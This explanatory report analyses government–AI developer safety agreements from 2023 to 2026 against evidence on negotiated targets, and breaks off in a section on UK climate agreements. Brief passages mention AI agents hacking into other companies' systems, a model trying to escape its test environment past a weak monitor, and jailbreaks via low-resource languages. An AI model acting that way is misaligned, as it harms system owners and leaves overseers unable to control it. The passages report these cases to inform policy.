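# Negotiated AI safety agreements between governments and developers: targets, public reporting and what the numbers show

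## What a negotiated agreement with reported targets is

A negotiated agreement is a set of commitments that an organisation makes after bargaining with a government over their content, whether or not a court could enforce them. Many of these agreements contain targets, and many require the organisation to publish its results against them. Governments have made such agreements with chemical manufacturers, electricity suppliers and local councils, and since 2023 with developers of artificial intelligence. The most recent with AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"), which the US president and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. All these agreements raise the question of what the public learns when a government and an organisation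 agree on targets and publish the results.

In a negotiated agreement, the government and the firms write the terms together. A law, by contrast, is written by a parliament or regulator and applies to every firm in its scope, including those that would never have agreed to it. A company writes its own unilateral policy and can change it at will. The two sides also bargain over a procurement contract, but there the government is a customer that pays for goods or services and can sue if they aren't delivered. A negotiated agreement mostly benefits third parties, such as people downwind of a chimney, and the government often offers restraint rather than money. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) found that the public side generally undertakes not to introduce a new standard or tax unless the industry misses its target. The paper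 puts schemes in which a public body writes the standard alone and firms choose whether to join in a separate category.

Legal force varies widely. In the sample that Börkey and Lévêque reproduce, 90% of Dutch agreements were binding, while 97% of German ones were not. German constitutional law did not allow the government to sign such deals with organised interests, so officials took part in the bargaining and then recognised the outcome informally, for instance at a press conference. The European Commission noted in a 2002 communication that people usually use the word "agreement" even for industry commitments that are legally unilateral. A document's title therefore doesn't reliably show whether the government had any part in its content, and readers have to check.

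### The five working parts

In a simple case, a health ministry and a hospital agree that 95% of patients who come to the emergency department will leave it within four hours, for a ward, another hospital or home. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a standard with these numbers for its accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The government set that standard nationally, so an agreement between one ministry and one hospital is a simplification, but the details of the example come from the English record.

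**The bargain** is what each side gives. The ministry wants shorter waits and offers money, time or relief from some other rule, and the hospital commits to meeting a target by a set date. *Understanding the Role of Policy Targets in National and International Governance* (Lester and Neuhoff, 2009) describes roughly similar deals that English local councils made with central government, usually for three years, in return for grants and lighter administrative requirements. Even the national A&E standard is partly negotiated. According to *NHS England agrees new A&E target*, a report in the health-service trade publication HSJ, the government and NHS England, which runs the service, agreed an interim goal of 78%.

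**The indicator** is the quantity that the hospital measures, here the share of patients who leave A&E within four hours. Its exact wording matters. The King's Fund's *What's going on with A&E waiting times* explains that the time is measured from arrival to departure, not to when a clinician first sees the patient. A hospital could therefore have a doctor see every patient on arrival and still miss the target. It could also meet the target by moving patients to a ward where they receive little care for the next few hours.

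**The report** is what the public gets to read. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) gives national performance against the A&E waiting-time standard, which the NHS last met in 2013-14, at 95.7%. Performance fell to a low of 70.8% in 2022-23 and partly recovered to 74.9% in 2025-26. These national figures combine different types of department. Minor injury units and specialist departments achieve about 96% or better, while the major departments, which treat most of the patients and the sickest of them, achieved 60.9% in 2025-26. A hospital could therefore raise its combined figure by opening a minor injuries unit, without shortening the wait for its sickest patients.

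**The check** is work by someone other than the hospital to establish whether the figure is right. For example, the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* reports that the UK Statistics Authority raised formal concerns with NHS England about changes in how hospitals recorded their data. A review announced in January 2018 covered the reporting of activity at minor units. The Authority was satisfied by that November, though the Nuffield Trust writes that some concerns about data quality remain. A check can also examine more than accuracy, as when the National Audit Office asks whether extra spending improved care.

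**The consequence** is what follows when the hospital hits or misses the target. According to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), an English hospital that missed the 95% level in a given week in 2011/12 was penalized about $300 for every patient who stayed past four hours that week, while the average payment was $140 per patient. Managers who kept missing the target risked their jobs. NHS England also uses milder consequences, such as sorting weak performers into tiers and sending them help.

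### What the number stands for

The four-hour share is an indicator, and it becomes a target once it has a required level and a date, such as "95% by next March". It is also a proxy, meaning an indicator reported in place of something that matters more but is harder to measure. Patients come to hospital to get well, and leaving within four hours is at best a sign, though a reasonable one, that the hospital is treating them properly. The National Audit Office cites an official analysis in which people who waited 12 hours or more were twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as those who waited two. According to the Nuffield Trust, the risk still rises with waiting time after adjusting for clinical and social differences, which matters because sicker people may wait longer.

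A related distinction separates outputs from outcomes. An output is what an organisation does, and an outcome is what changes in the world. Lester and Neuhoff lay these out as a chain, with inputs such as staff and money at the start. The English figures show how loose the links can be. Between March 2021 and March 2025 the number of hospital consultants rose by 26% and the number of nurses by 23%, with no similar improvement in waits. NHS England also achieved most of the aims in its 2023 recovery plan, yet the four-hour share went only from 71.5% to 74.3% in a year, short of an interim goal of 76%. The National Audit Office counts even waiting times as outputs, and criticises NHS England for lacking national data on how well patients progress once they are inside the hospital. (The dated milestones that the Accord's signatories accepted in December 2026 are outputs too: CNA's *US administration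 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists, among others, hiring an external auditor by the end of that month.)

The baseline is what would have happened without the agreement. The agreement's additional effect is the reported improvement minus the improvement in the baseline. Suppose the hospital goes from 80% to 90%, but a new wing it was already building would have brought it to 87%. The agreement produced three of the ten points of progress in the report.

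Baselines have to be estimated, and this takes ingenuity. Gruber and colleagues had no systematic data on waits from before the English target came into force in 2004, and no comparison group, because the target applied to every public hospital at once. They found a very large spike in the distribution of waits at four hours, estimated what the distribution would have looked like without the target, and took the difference. Affected patients waited 21 minutes less (about 8%), and those who would have waited more than four hours without the target but waited less than four with it saved 59 minutes on average. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% and deaths within a year by 3%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, some of them apparently just to meet the target, and government payments for inpatient care rose by roughly 5%.

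The target distorted medical decisions but, on this estimate, still saved lives. The estimate assumes that patients whose waits the target shortened were much like the others, which the economists could test only on the characteristics in their data. It also excludes any effect the hospitals' new tracking systems had on their own. The web summary of the Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services* presents the 14% as a fall in deaths among people attending A&E, but the figure applies only to patients whose waits the target changed.

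### Why governments negotiate, and the usual worry

One reason for a government to negotiate targets rather than legislate is that it often doesn't know what to demand. A ministry has to guess what it would cost a factory to cut its emissions, which the factory knows. Börkey and Lévêque report that most countries chose agreements for waste management because the technology was uncertain and officials needed the industry's help to work out which objectives were realistic. Law is also slow. *Voluntary Approaches*, a 1998 European policy brief from the Research Network on Market-Based Instruments for Sustainable Development, points to lengthening legislative processes and the rising administrative cost of direct regulation. People may also do better at meeting a target they helped set, and the Institute for Government advises ministers to develop targets with those who must meet them. The 1998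 brief adds two less flattering reasons: environmental taxes are hard to introduce, and industry lobbies like agreements.

The standard worry is that the party bound by an agreement shapes its own test. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's interests come to dominate the public's in the making of a rule, and negotiation with the industry is an obvious place to look for it. German industry's climate pledge is the textbook case. In 1995 the industry federations pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions or energy intensity by up to 20% by 2005, later fixed at 20% from a 1990 base, and the federal government held back further climate legislation in return. But emissions in the participating associations had already fallen by 26% between 1990 and 1995, largely because of the restructuring of East German industry. The Research Network's brief puts German industry as a whole at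 80% of the way to its target on the day of the announcement. The pledged improvement in energy efficiency, 1.2% a year, was below the 1.8% that Germany had averaged from 1970 to 1993. Industry replied that the easy savings were gone, which may have been partly true, but a branch-by-branch forecast found the target unambitious nearly everywhere except in tiles and glass. Readers could have learned almost nothing about what the agreement achieved from an accurate report that German industry had met its target.

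This worry applies less to the Netherlands, where a process involving parliament set the environmental targets and industry negotiated only the means and the timetable. Firms also influence ordinary regulation by lobbying against draft standards and, as Börkey and Lévêque note, tend to get them weakened. Negotiation makes it more urgent to ask who proposed the indicator and who proposed the level, but it doesn't by itself show that either was badly chosen.

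### Meaningful safety information

Reported safety information is meaningful if it would have looked different had the system been less safe, and if it could change a decision by someone with power over the system, such as a regulator, a customer or a board.

The second part can be expressed by comparing the chance of seeing this report if the system is safe with the chance of seeing it if the system is unsafe. If the two are equal, even a long report should not change how worried a reader is. The further apart they are, the more the reader has learned.

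A report can pass either part and fail the other. A hospital's statement that all its staff completed safety training might well reassure a board, but a safe hospital and a dangerous one could both publish it. Accurate death rates would differ between the two hospitals, but if they are published five years late, they may come too late to affect any decision.

England's four-hour A&E figure easily passes the first part, given the fines and sackings. Its record on the second part is mixed. The figure falls when waits lengthen, and waits seem to affect deaths, so it does provide real information. But *Performing or not performing*, an analysis of A&E data, compared two hospitals with near-identical results for 2014-15.

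At one hospital, 4.68% of patients stayed longer than four hours, and at the other, 4.49% did. But 20.83% of all patients at the first hospital left in the last 20 minutes before the deadline, compared with 8.56% at the second. The data include no clinical detail, so they can't establish that care was worse at the first hospital. They do show that the two departments worked very differently, which a reader could not have known from the headline figure. That figure also counts a five-hour stay and a 25-hour stay as the same failure, and the National Audit Office estimates that more than 500,000 patients stayed longer than 24 hours in 2025.

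The same test applies to AI. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are examples, and all three signed the Accord. Like the hospital, a frontier developer usually knows far more about its own operations than the government it negotiates with.

Much of what a developer can report about safety comes from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A tester might send a model several hundred requests for help with a crime and count the refusals, or set it hacking exercises and count how many it completes. The score is an indicator, and nearly always a proxy, because the harm that matters would happen outside the test.

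The number of evaluations that a developer reports running is an output, and a dangerous model could have undergone just as many. The share of attacks that the developer's safeguards blocked comes closer to passing the second part of the test, if the testers attacked about as hard as a real adversary would.

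## What AI developers have agreed with governments, and what they delivered

AI developers have made five notable sets of promises to governments since 2023, and almost none include a numerical target. The companies have mostly agreed to actions such as testing their models, publishing documents and hiring people. Even when a promise has a deadline, a company can keep it by doing the task by then, however well or badly.

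### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. They also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly on what models can and can't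 do, to research risks to society, and to build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments has a date. The one on public reporting comes closest to a regular duty, since the companies said they would publish a report, including their safety evaluations, with each significant new model. But each company chose which evaluations to run and how to present them, so readers could not easily compare reports from different companies. The companies also promised security testing, partly by independent experts. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the announcement, noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

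The bargain was also looser than the German climate pledge, in which the government held back legislation in return. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive entry for the document, notes that the administration was developing an executive order and intended to pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies presented the commitments as a stopgap until regulation covered the same issues. AGORA classes the document as one enacted by a private-sector company, although the White House announced it.

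### How well the companies kept them

The most careful attempt to measure whether companies kept their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, which appeared at AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics. They used public evidence to score 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

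The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, meaning they had published nothing about their security that met the rubric. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so a few companies had published a fair amount.

The 11 companies that scored zero may have left their weights unprotected, or they may have had good security and kept quiet about it, perhaps because a detailed description would help a thief. Outsiders can't tell which. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify. That would help, though there is a limit to how much a company can safely make public about its security.

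A rubric that relies on published material also tends to favour companies that are good at publishing. Anyone can read a well-written account of a red-teaming exercise and give the company credit for it, but it takes much more access to find out whether the testers had two days or two months, or whether the company fixed the problems they found.

Differences between the companies also make the ranking harder to interpret. The commitments were meant for generative models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, but the signatories included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce as well as OpenAI and Google. A company that never trained such a model would have had less to report, so a low score might mean either that it neglected a commitment or that the commitment hardly applied to it.

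Part of OpenAI's 83% may describe things it would have done anyway. Before the White House event, it had published a long safety document with GPT-4 in March 2023 and launched a programme that April to pay outsiders for finding security flaws. A single score taken afterwards can't separate such steps from changes that the commitments caused.

The scores still have some use, because a customer or legislator who sees a zero can ask the company about it. But they mostly measure disclosure, so a company could raise its score considerably by publishing more without making its models any less dangerous.

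### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, did include a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. The signatories were a more international group than the one at the White House and included Zhipu AI from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

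A framework of this kind is a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing. The signatories agreed to assess risks over the life of a model and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they could reduce it. They also agreed to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep them there.

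That last promise is the most demanding in any of the five agreements, but how much it requires depends on where the threshold is set. In effect, the governments negotiated a deadline for publishing and left the companies to set the thresholds, which mattered more, with input from governments "as appropriate". The commitments don't require a threshold to be a number. A typical one describes a capability, such as significantly helping someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and two honest people could disagree about whether a given model had reached it.

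METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments. Publishing a policy was the only one of those commitments with a deadline, and ten months after it had passed, 60% of the 20 signatories had done so.

The count of twelve is useful, but it overstates what Seoul achieved. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. The agreement can therefore account for at most nine of the twelve, and some of those nine may have been imitating their competitors. Counts from 2026 onwards will be even harder to interpret, because a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

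The count also gives every document the same weight. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft policy around the time of the Paris summit. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the draft applied only to models xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI published a fuller policy in August 2025. A tally made in February 2025 would have had to count the draft as a policy or leave it out, and either choice would have been slightly inaccurate.

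The count also doesn't show whether a company has weakened its policy or is following it. Google, one of the twelve, released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety documentation only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for it after a release, so their text can't settle the dispute.

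### Usage data and government testing

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share aggregated, anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures.

The usage data is the closest thing to a regularly reported indicator in any of these agreements, but it has little to do with safety. Governments want it mainly to see how AI affects jobs and skills. If the share of conversations about programming rose from 30% to 40%, a reader would learn something about the labour market but almost nothing about whether the model was dangerous.

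The case for multilingual testing is stronger. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time when they could try several such languages. The same requests almost never worked in English, so a developer that reported only English results would have looked very safe. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the figure is not evidence about current ones, but it shows why a government might want results broken down by language. However, the New Delhi commitment only requires a company to improve its evaluation, not to reach any particular level of safety.

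In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary testing of frontier models before release. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it published results from two joint tests with its British counterpart, one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

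Those results meet the test for meaningful information better than almost anything else the agreements have produced. The American testers tried publicly known tricks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards and got past them in most cases. Stronger safeguards would have led to a different published finding. It was also an unflattering result about a named product, published by someone other than its maker within weeks of the model's release, while customers could still act on it.

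It isn't clear that the 2026 arrangement will produce anything comparable. On 4 August the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end the confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the meeting led to a new voluntary framework for government review, that the rules were not public, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. The government may well be learning a great deal from its tests, but outsiders can't judge whether it is because they don't know what a model has to do to pass, or whether a model can fail.

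### The Accord

The latest of the five agreements is the Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its full name uses the term "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered government agencies on the day of the signing to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says it is one page long and lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

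The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. The companies agree to four "layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
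- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The signed text of the Accord contains no dates or numbers. The one outcome it specifies, in its first layer, is that models should not break into other people's systems. Such a commitment is unusual among promises from AI developers, but the companies had good reason to include it, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Although such incidents could be counted, the Accord doesn't require anyone to count them or publish the total.

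The wording of the third layer limits what an audit can establish. The auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company installs a monitor that catches only a model's crudest attempts to escape its test environment. If the monitor catches those attempts reliably, an auditor who follows the text can report that it works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so this gap may narrow.

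444's *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the Guardian, adds that none of the four layers involves a public authority. There is no commitment to publish the details of the independent assessments, and the companies appear free to choose their own evaluators, appoint their own oversight boards and decide which results to release. A bad audit could therefore be known only to the auditor, the company's staff and its directors, not the public. It might still make models safer, because directors can stop a release.

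It is unclear what the government gave in return. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the signing as an indication that the United States will stick to self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Neither describes a written promise of restraint. The text even leaves room for later rules, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Much of it is written in the companies' own voice ("each of our companies are committed to doing this"), and it is hard to tell from the document how much, if at all, the White House bargained over the content. Zuckerberg called the result a start and said the whole industry had agreed on it.

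### The December milestones

The White House's AI task force formally adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and announced the Accord's first dates. The list of participants names SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX now owns xAI. CNA reported the main terms, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) gives some further detail.

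By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor for the same purpose;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for putting internal technical controls in place in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biology.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the Accord.

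The companies "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor, and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they said only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting. A company whose committee doesn't meet until March would arguably not have broken the agreement.

All five milestones are outputs. In September the companies promised to implement robust controls, and in December they promised that by the end of the month they would announce a plan for implementing them. Nobody has announced a date by which the controls must work, and there is no deadline for the first audit or for fixing any problems it finds.

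The order of the deadlines is also a little odd. The auditor should be in place by the end of December, but the minimum standards for the controls are due a month later, so at first the auditor may have no agreed standards to audit against. The signatories stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal safety mechanisms, and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. When a board committee meets in late January, the auditor may have been at work for only four weeks, so even directors who review compliance in good faith could find little to review.

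Some companies are already close to the target. OpenAI's board has had an independent safety committee since September 2024, so OpenAI could meet the fifth milestone by holding a meeting it might well have held anyway. Meeting the same milestone could be a real change for a company whose board has never had such a committee. A report that all six companies had met it would not show this difference.

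Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems right in one respect, since a company can be late on a promise to work with an auditor only if the promise has a deadline. A company that has hired nobody by New Year's Day will have plainly missed its target, which would be a bad sign because the target is so easy to meet. Readers would learn much less from a company meeting the target, since one with dangerous models can hire an auditor too. Even a failure might go unnoticed, because the roadmap is the only one of the three steps due in December that the companies have clearly agreed to announce. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so there was no delivery to report.

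### The agreements side by side

The table leaves out the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is tied to binding law, and the G7's reporting framework, which is mainly a common format for company reports.

| Agreement | Target | Report | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | None with a date | A public report with each significant new model | Some red-teaming by outsiders; no check on compliance | None |
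| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | The framework, and public information on how the company applies it | None required | None |
| New Delhi commitments (February 2026) | No required level of safety | Aggregated data on usage | None known | None known |
| US pre-release testing (June 2026) | None made public | Rules for review not public | The government tests the model | None; taking part is voluntary |
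| The Accord (September 2026) | Five steps, due on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | A roadmap; no duty to publish audit findings | An auditor whom the company hires, and a committee of its board | None |

The companies that signed in 2023 and 2024 promised to publish a good deal of information, but no one was required to verify it. The two American arrangements of 2026 involve more checking, by government testers in one and hired auditors in the other, but so far no one has promised to publish the findings. The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made an outside tester's results public, under agreements that were just as voluntary.

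## How targets are bargained when one side knows more

None of the five AI agreements requires a numerical level of safety, but a future one might, and the two sides would then have to negotiate the number. The developer would know what it does now, what it plans to do next year and roughly what it would cost to do more. The government would know little beyond what the developer had told it. Economists call this information asymmetry, and in negotiations it tends to produce a target that the better-informed side already expected to reach.

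### A target the developer was going to reach anyway

Suppose a developer runs AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and testing software. A person or another program checks 70% of the agents' activity for signs of misbehavior. The government wants the developer to check more. The developer has already paid for software that will raise that share to 90% within a year, but the government doesn't know this.

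Officials ask what is feasible. The developer answers, truthfully, that full coverage would be very expensive, and offers 85%. The officials have no cost figures of their own to dispute this, and 85% is well above the current 70%, so they agree. A year later the developer reports 90%, which is also the baseline, the level it would have reached without the agreement. The agreement therefore had no additional effect, although readers see a gain of 20 points and a company that beat its target by five.

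The agreement could even reduce coverage. If the developer's managers come to see 85% as what outsiders expect, they might postpone the last part of the installation. Coverage would then be five percentage points lower than without the agreement, and the company could still announce that it had met its target.

This can happen without anyone lying. If a company expects to reach 90% but its software projects often run late, it would sensibly promise 85%, because missing a public target is embarrassing.

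The government could ask for more than the developer offers, but officials don't know how much more to ask for. Suppose they think the developer's own plans are equally likely to take it to 70%, 80% or 90% coverage. Suppose also that the developer would add at most five points of coverage in return for what the government is offering, perhaps a promise to hold off on legislation. A developer that planned to stay at 70% would then accept any target up to 75%, one that planned on 80% would accept up to 85%, and one that planned on 90% would accept up to 95%. A developer that refuses to sign carries on with its own plans.

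| Target the government insists on | Chance that the developer signs | Average additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 in 3 | 1.7 points |
| 85% | 2 in 3 | 1.7 points |
| 95% | 1 in 3 | 1.7 points |

Whichever target the officials pick, the agreement adds five points in one case out of three and nothing in the other two. If they knew the developer's plans, they could get five points every time. (The three averages come out equal only because the made-up numbers are evenly spaced.)

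The officials have a reason to prefer 75%, though, because it is the only target the developer is certain to sign. That matters a lot to a minister who has already announced a signing ceremony. The easy target would also look fine afterwards, because the developer would on average report a rise from 70% to almost 82%, although the agreement would have caused less than two points of that rise.

### The ratchet effect

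A government that bargains repeatedly can learn from the results. Once the developer has reported 90%, officials know that 90% was possible, and they will probably ask for at least that much next time. The developer can foresee this, so it has a reason to hold back this year to keep next year's target lower. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers knew it well, because planners tended to raise the quota of any factory that exceeded its plan.

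Weitzman calculated how strong the effect is in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a company earns $1 million for every point by which it beats its target, and the government then raises next year's target by half of the excess. One extra point this year earns the company $1 million now. It also raises next year's target by half a point and the following year's by a quarter of a point, so the company loses $500,000, then $250,000, with the loss halving each year after that. At an interest rate of 10%, those losses are worth about $830,000 today, which leaves the company a net gain of only about $170,000.

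In general, if r is the interest rate and λ (lambda) is the share of the excess that the government adds to the next target, the company keeps a fraction r/(r + λ) of the reward. With the numbers above, that is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one sixth. The formula assumes that the company looks far ahead and the government never changes its rule, so real incentives will usually be stronger than this. But the fraction is small for almost any plausible interest rate, unless the government barely raises the target after good results.

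A government can weaken the ratchet by fixing targets for several years. Chile did something similar when it privatised its telephone network. Shirley (1996) explains in *Enterprise Contracts* that the government based prices on the costs of a hypothetical efficient company and reviewed them only every five years, so the real company could keep any savings until the next review. The drawback is that a target based on bad information also stays in place for years. This is a serious problem for AI, since a target that officials negotiated in 2021 for monitoring agents would have been meaningless by 2026.

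### State enterprises with good report cards

Governments have bargained over targets most often with companies they own. In a performance contract, the managers of a state enterprise agree in writing to reach certain targets by a certain date. World Bank staff counted 565 such contracts in 32 developing countries in the mid-1990s, and about 103,000 more in China. The contracts appealed to governments that had not been evaluating their enterprises at all.

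Shirley compared the records of twelve companies in Ghana, India, Korea, Mexico, the Philippines and Senegal before and after they signed their contracts. All twelve were monopolies, in industries such as water, electricity and telecommunications. Her main measure was total factor productivity, a company's output relative to all the inputs used to produce it. After signing, three companies improved on their earlier trend, six carried on as before and three did substantially worse. In the academic version of the study, *Information, Incentives, and Commitment* (1998), Shirley and Xu also found no pattern of improvement that they could credit to the contracts.

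Twelve companies are a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They also compared each company only with its own past, not with companies that had no contracts. But the companies' official results contrast sharply with their productivity. In a 1998 World Bank note, Shirley reports that every company that received a score under its contract was rated at least satisfactory.

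The managers got these ratings largely through the bargaining. As Shirley and Xu (1997) put it in *Information, incentives, and commitment*, they used their advantage to manipulate the targets so that the government would judge their performance satisfactory. They had several ways to do this:

- In Korea, the telecommunications company had about 40 targets, which made it hard for anyone to tell whether it was doing well overall.
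- In Ghana, more than a third of the water company's targets changed every year, so officials couldn't easily follow its progress.
- In India, some negotiations went on for so long that the two sides ended up setting the targets equal to what the company had already achieved.

India's National Thermal Power Corporation had a different kind of easy target. Almost a third of its score depended on how much electricity it generated, and anyone who understood the business could have seen that burning more coal would meet that target. The company was rated "excellent", but its inputs had grown three times as fast as its output and its productivity had fallen below its level before the contract.

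The government officials negotiating the contracts were in a weak position. They depended on the companies for information, the companies' managers had higher pay and status, and responsibility for the contracts kept moving between agencies. Governments weakened their position further by breaking their own promises. Senegal's government, for instance, promised its electricity company that it would make other state enterprises pay their bills, but often didn't. A manager who can't rely on such promises has a legitimate reason to ask for an easier target.

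### What a comparison group adds

Shirley and Xu did a much larger study in China, using a survey of 769 state-owned manufacturers from 1980 to 1989. After removing firms with incomplete data, they compared 503 firms that had signed performance contracts to 63 that hadn't, and tracked each firm over time. They also adjusted for other reforms under way, such as letting managers decide what to produce.

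In the version they presented in January 2000, which is also in the Institute of Public Enterprises volume, the simplest estimate of the contracts' effect on productivity was close to zero. But firms seemed to sign when their productivity was already high, and when the economists allowed for this, the estimate became a loss of about 17%. The size of that loss is uncertain, partly because few firms had no contract and most of the others had been under contract for only two or three years. Still, none of their estimates showed a clear gain.

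The effects varied widely around the average. Shirley and Xu projected that a contract with all the worst features would cut productivity by 28%, and one with all the best features would raise it by 15%. An earlier version of their study put the share of firms that gained at 38%. The published version, *Empirical Effects of Performance Contracts* (Shirley and Xu, 2001), raises this to slightly more than half but still finds that the contracts did not help on average and may have done harm. A change that large between versions suggests that the exact share is unreliable.

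Contracts did better when they ran for longer, linked wages more closely to results and used profit as the main target instead of output or tax payments. A firm can increase its output by wasting materials, but it can't easily raise its profits that way. Contracts also did better in competitive industries, where officials could see how similar firms were doing.

Some local governments let would-be managers bid for the job by offering targets, which in theory should make them reveal what the firm can do. But the existing managers won 83 of the 94 auctions, and firms that held auctions had lower productivity than firms that didn't. Shirley and Xu suspect that the auctions were badly run. Insiders may also have known which targets were worth bidding for, while outsiders had to guess.

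Shirley's other World Bank evidence also suggests that competition helps. She looked at 20 contracts under which private companies ran state enterprises for a fee, and found that both profits and productivity improved in 13 of them. Ten of those 13 enterprises operated in competitive markets, and the managers of the other three had won their contracts through competitive bidding. This doesn't prove that better information made the difference, because the successful contracts were also mostly in hotels, farming and water, where results are relatively easy to measure, and the private managers usually had their own money at stake.

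Gunasekar and Sarkar (2014) found that performance contracts raised the profitability of Indian state enterprises by giving managers more freedom. They followed 214 enterprises from 1982 to 2011, comparing results before and after signing, and also against 81 enterprises that never signed. The finding held when they changed the comparison group.

This record is longer than that of either World Bank study, and it is evidence against dismissing such contracts. But it doesn't show that the targets were demanding. The Indian contracts both set targets for managers and gave them more freedom to run their companies, and Gunasekar and Sarkar attribute the gain to the freedom. They measured the gain by profit, which a company with little competition can raise by charging more.

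### A tax discount in exchange for a target

In 2001 the British government introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use. It added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in energy-intensive industries could avoid 80% of the tax by signing a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for energy use or carbon emissions. The government negotiated 44 such agreements with industry associations, and individual plants or groups of plants then took on their own targets.

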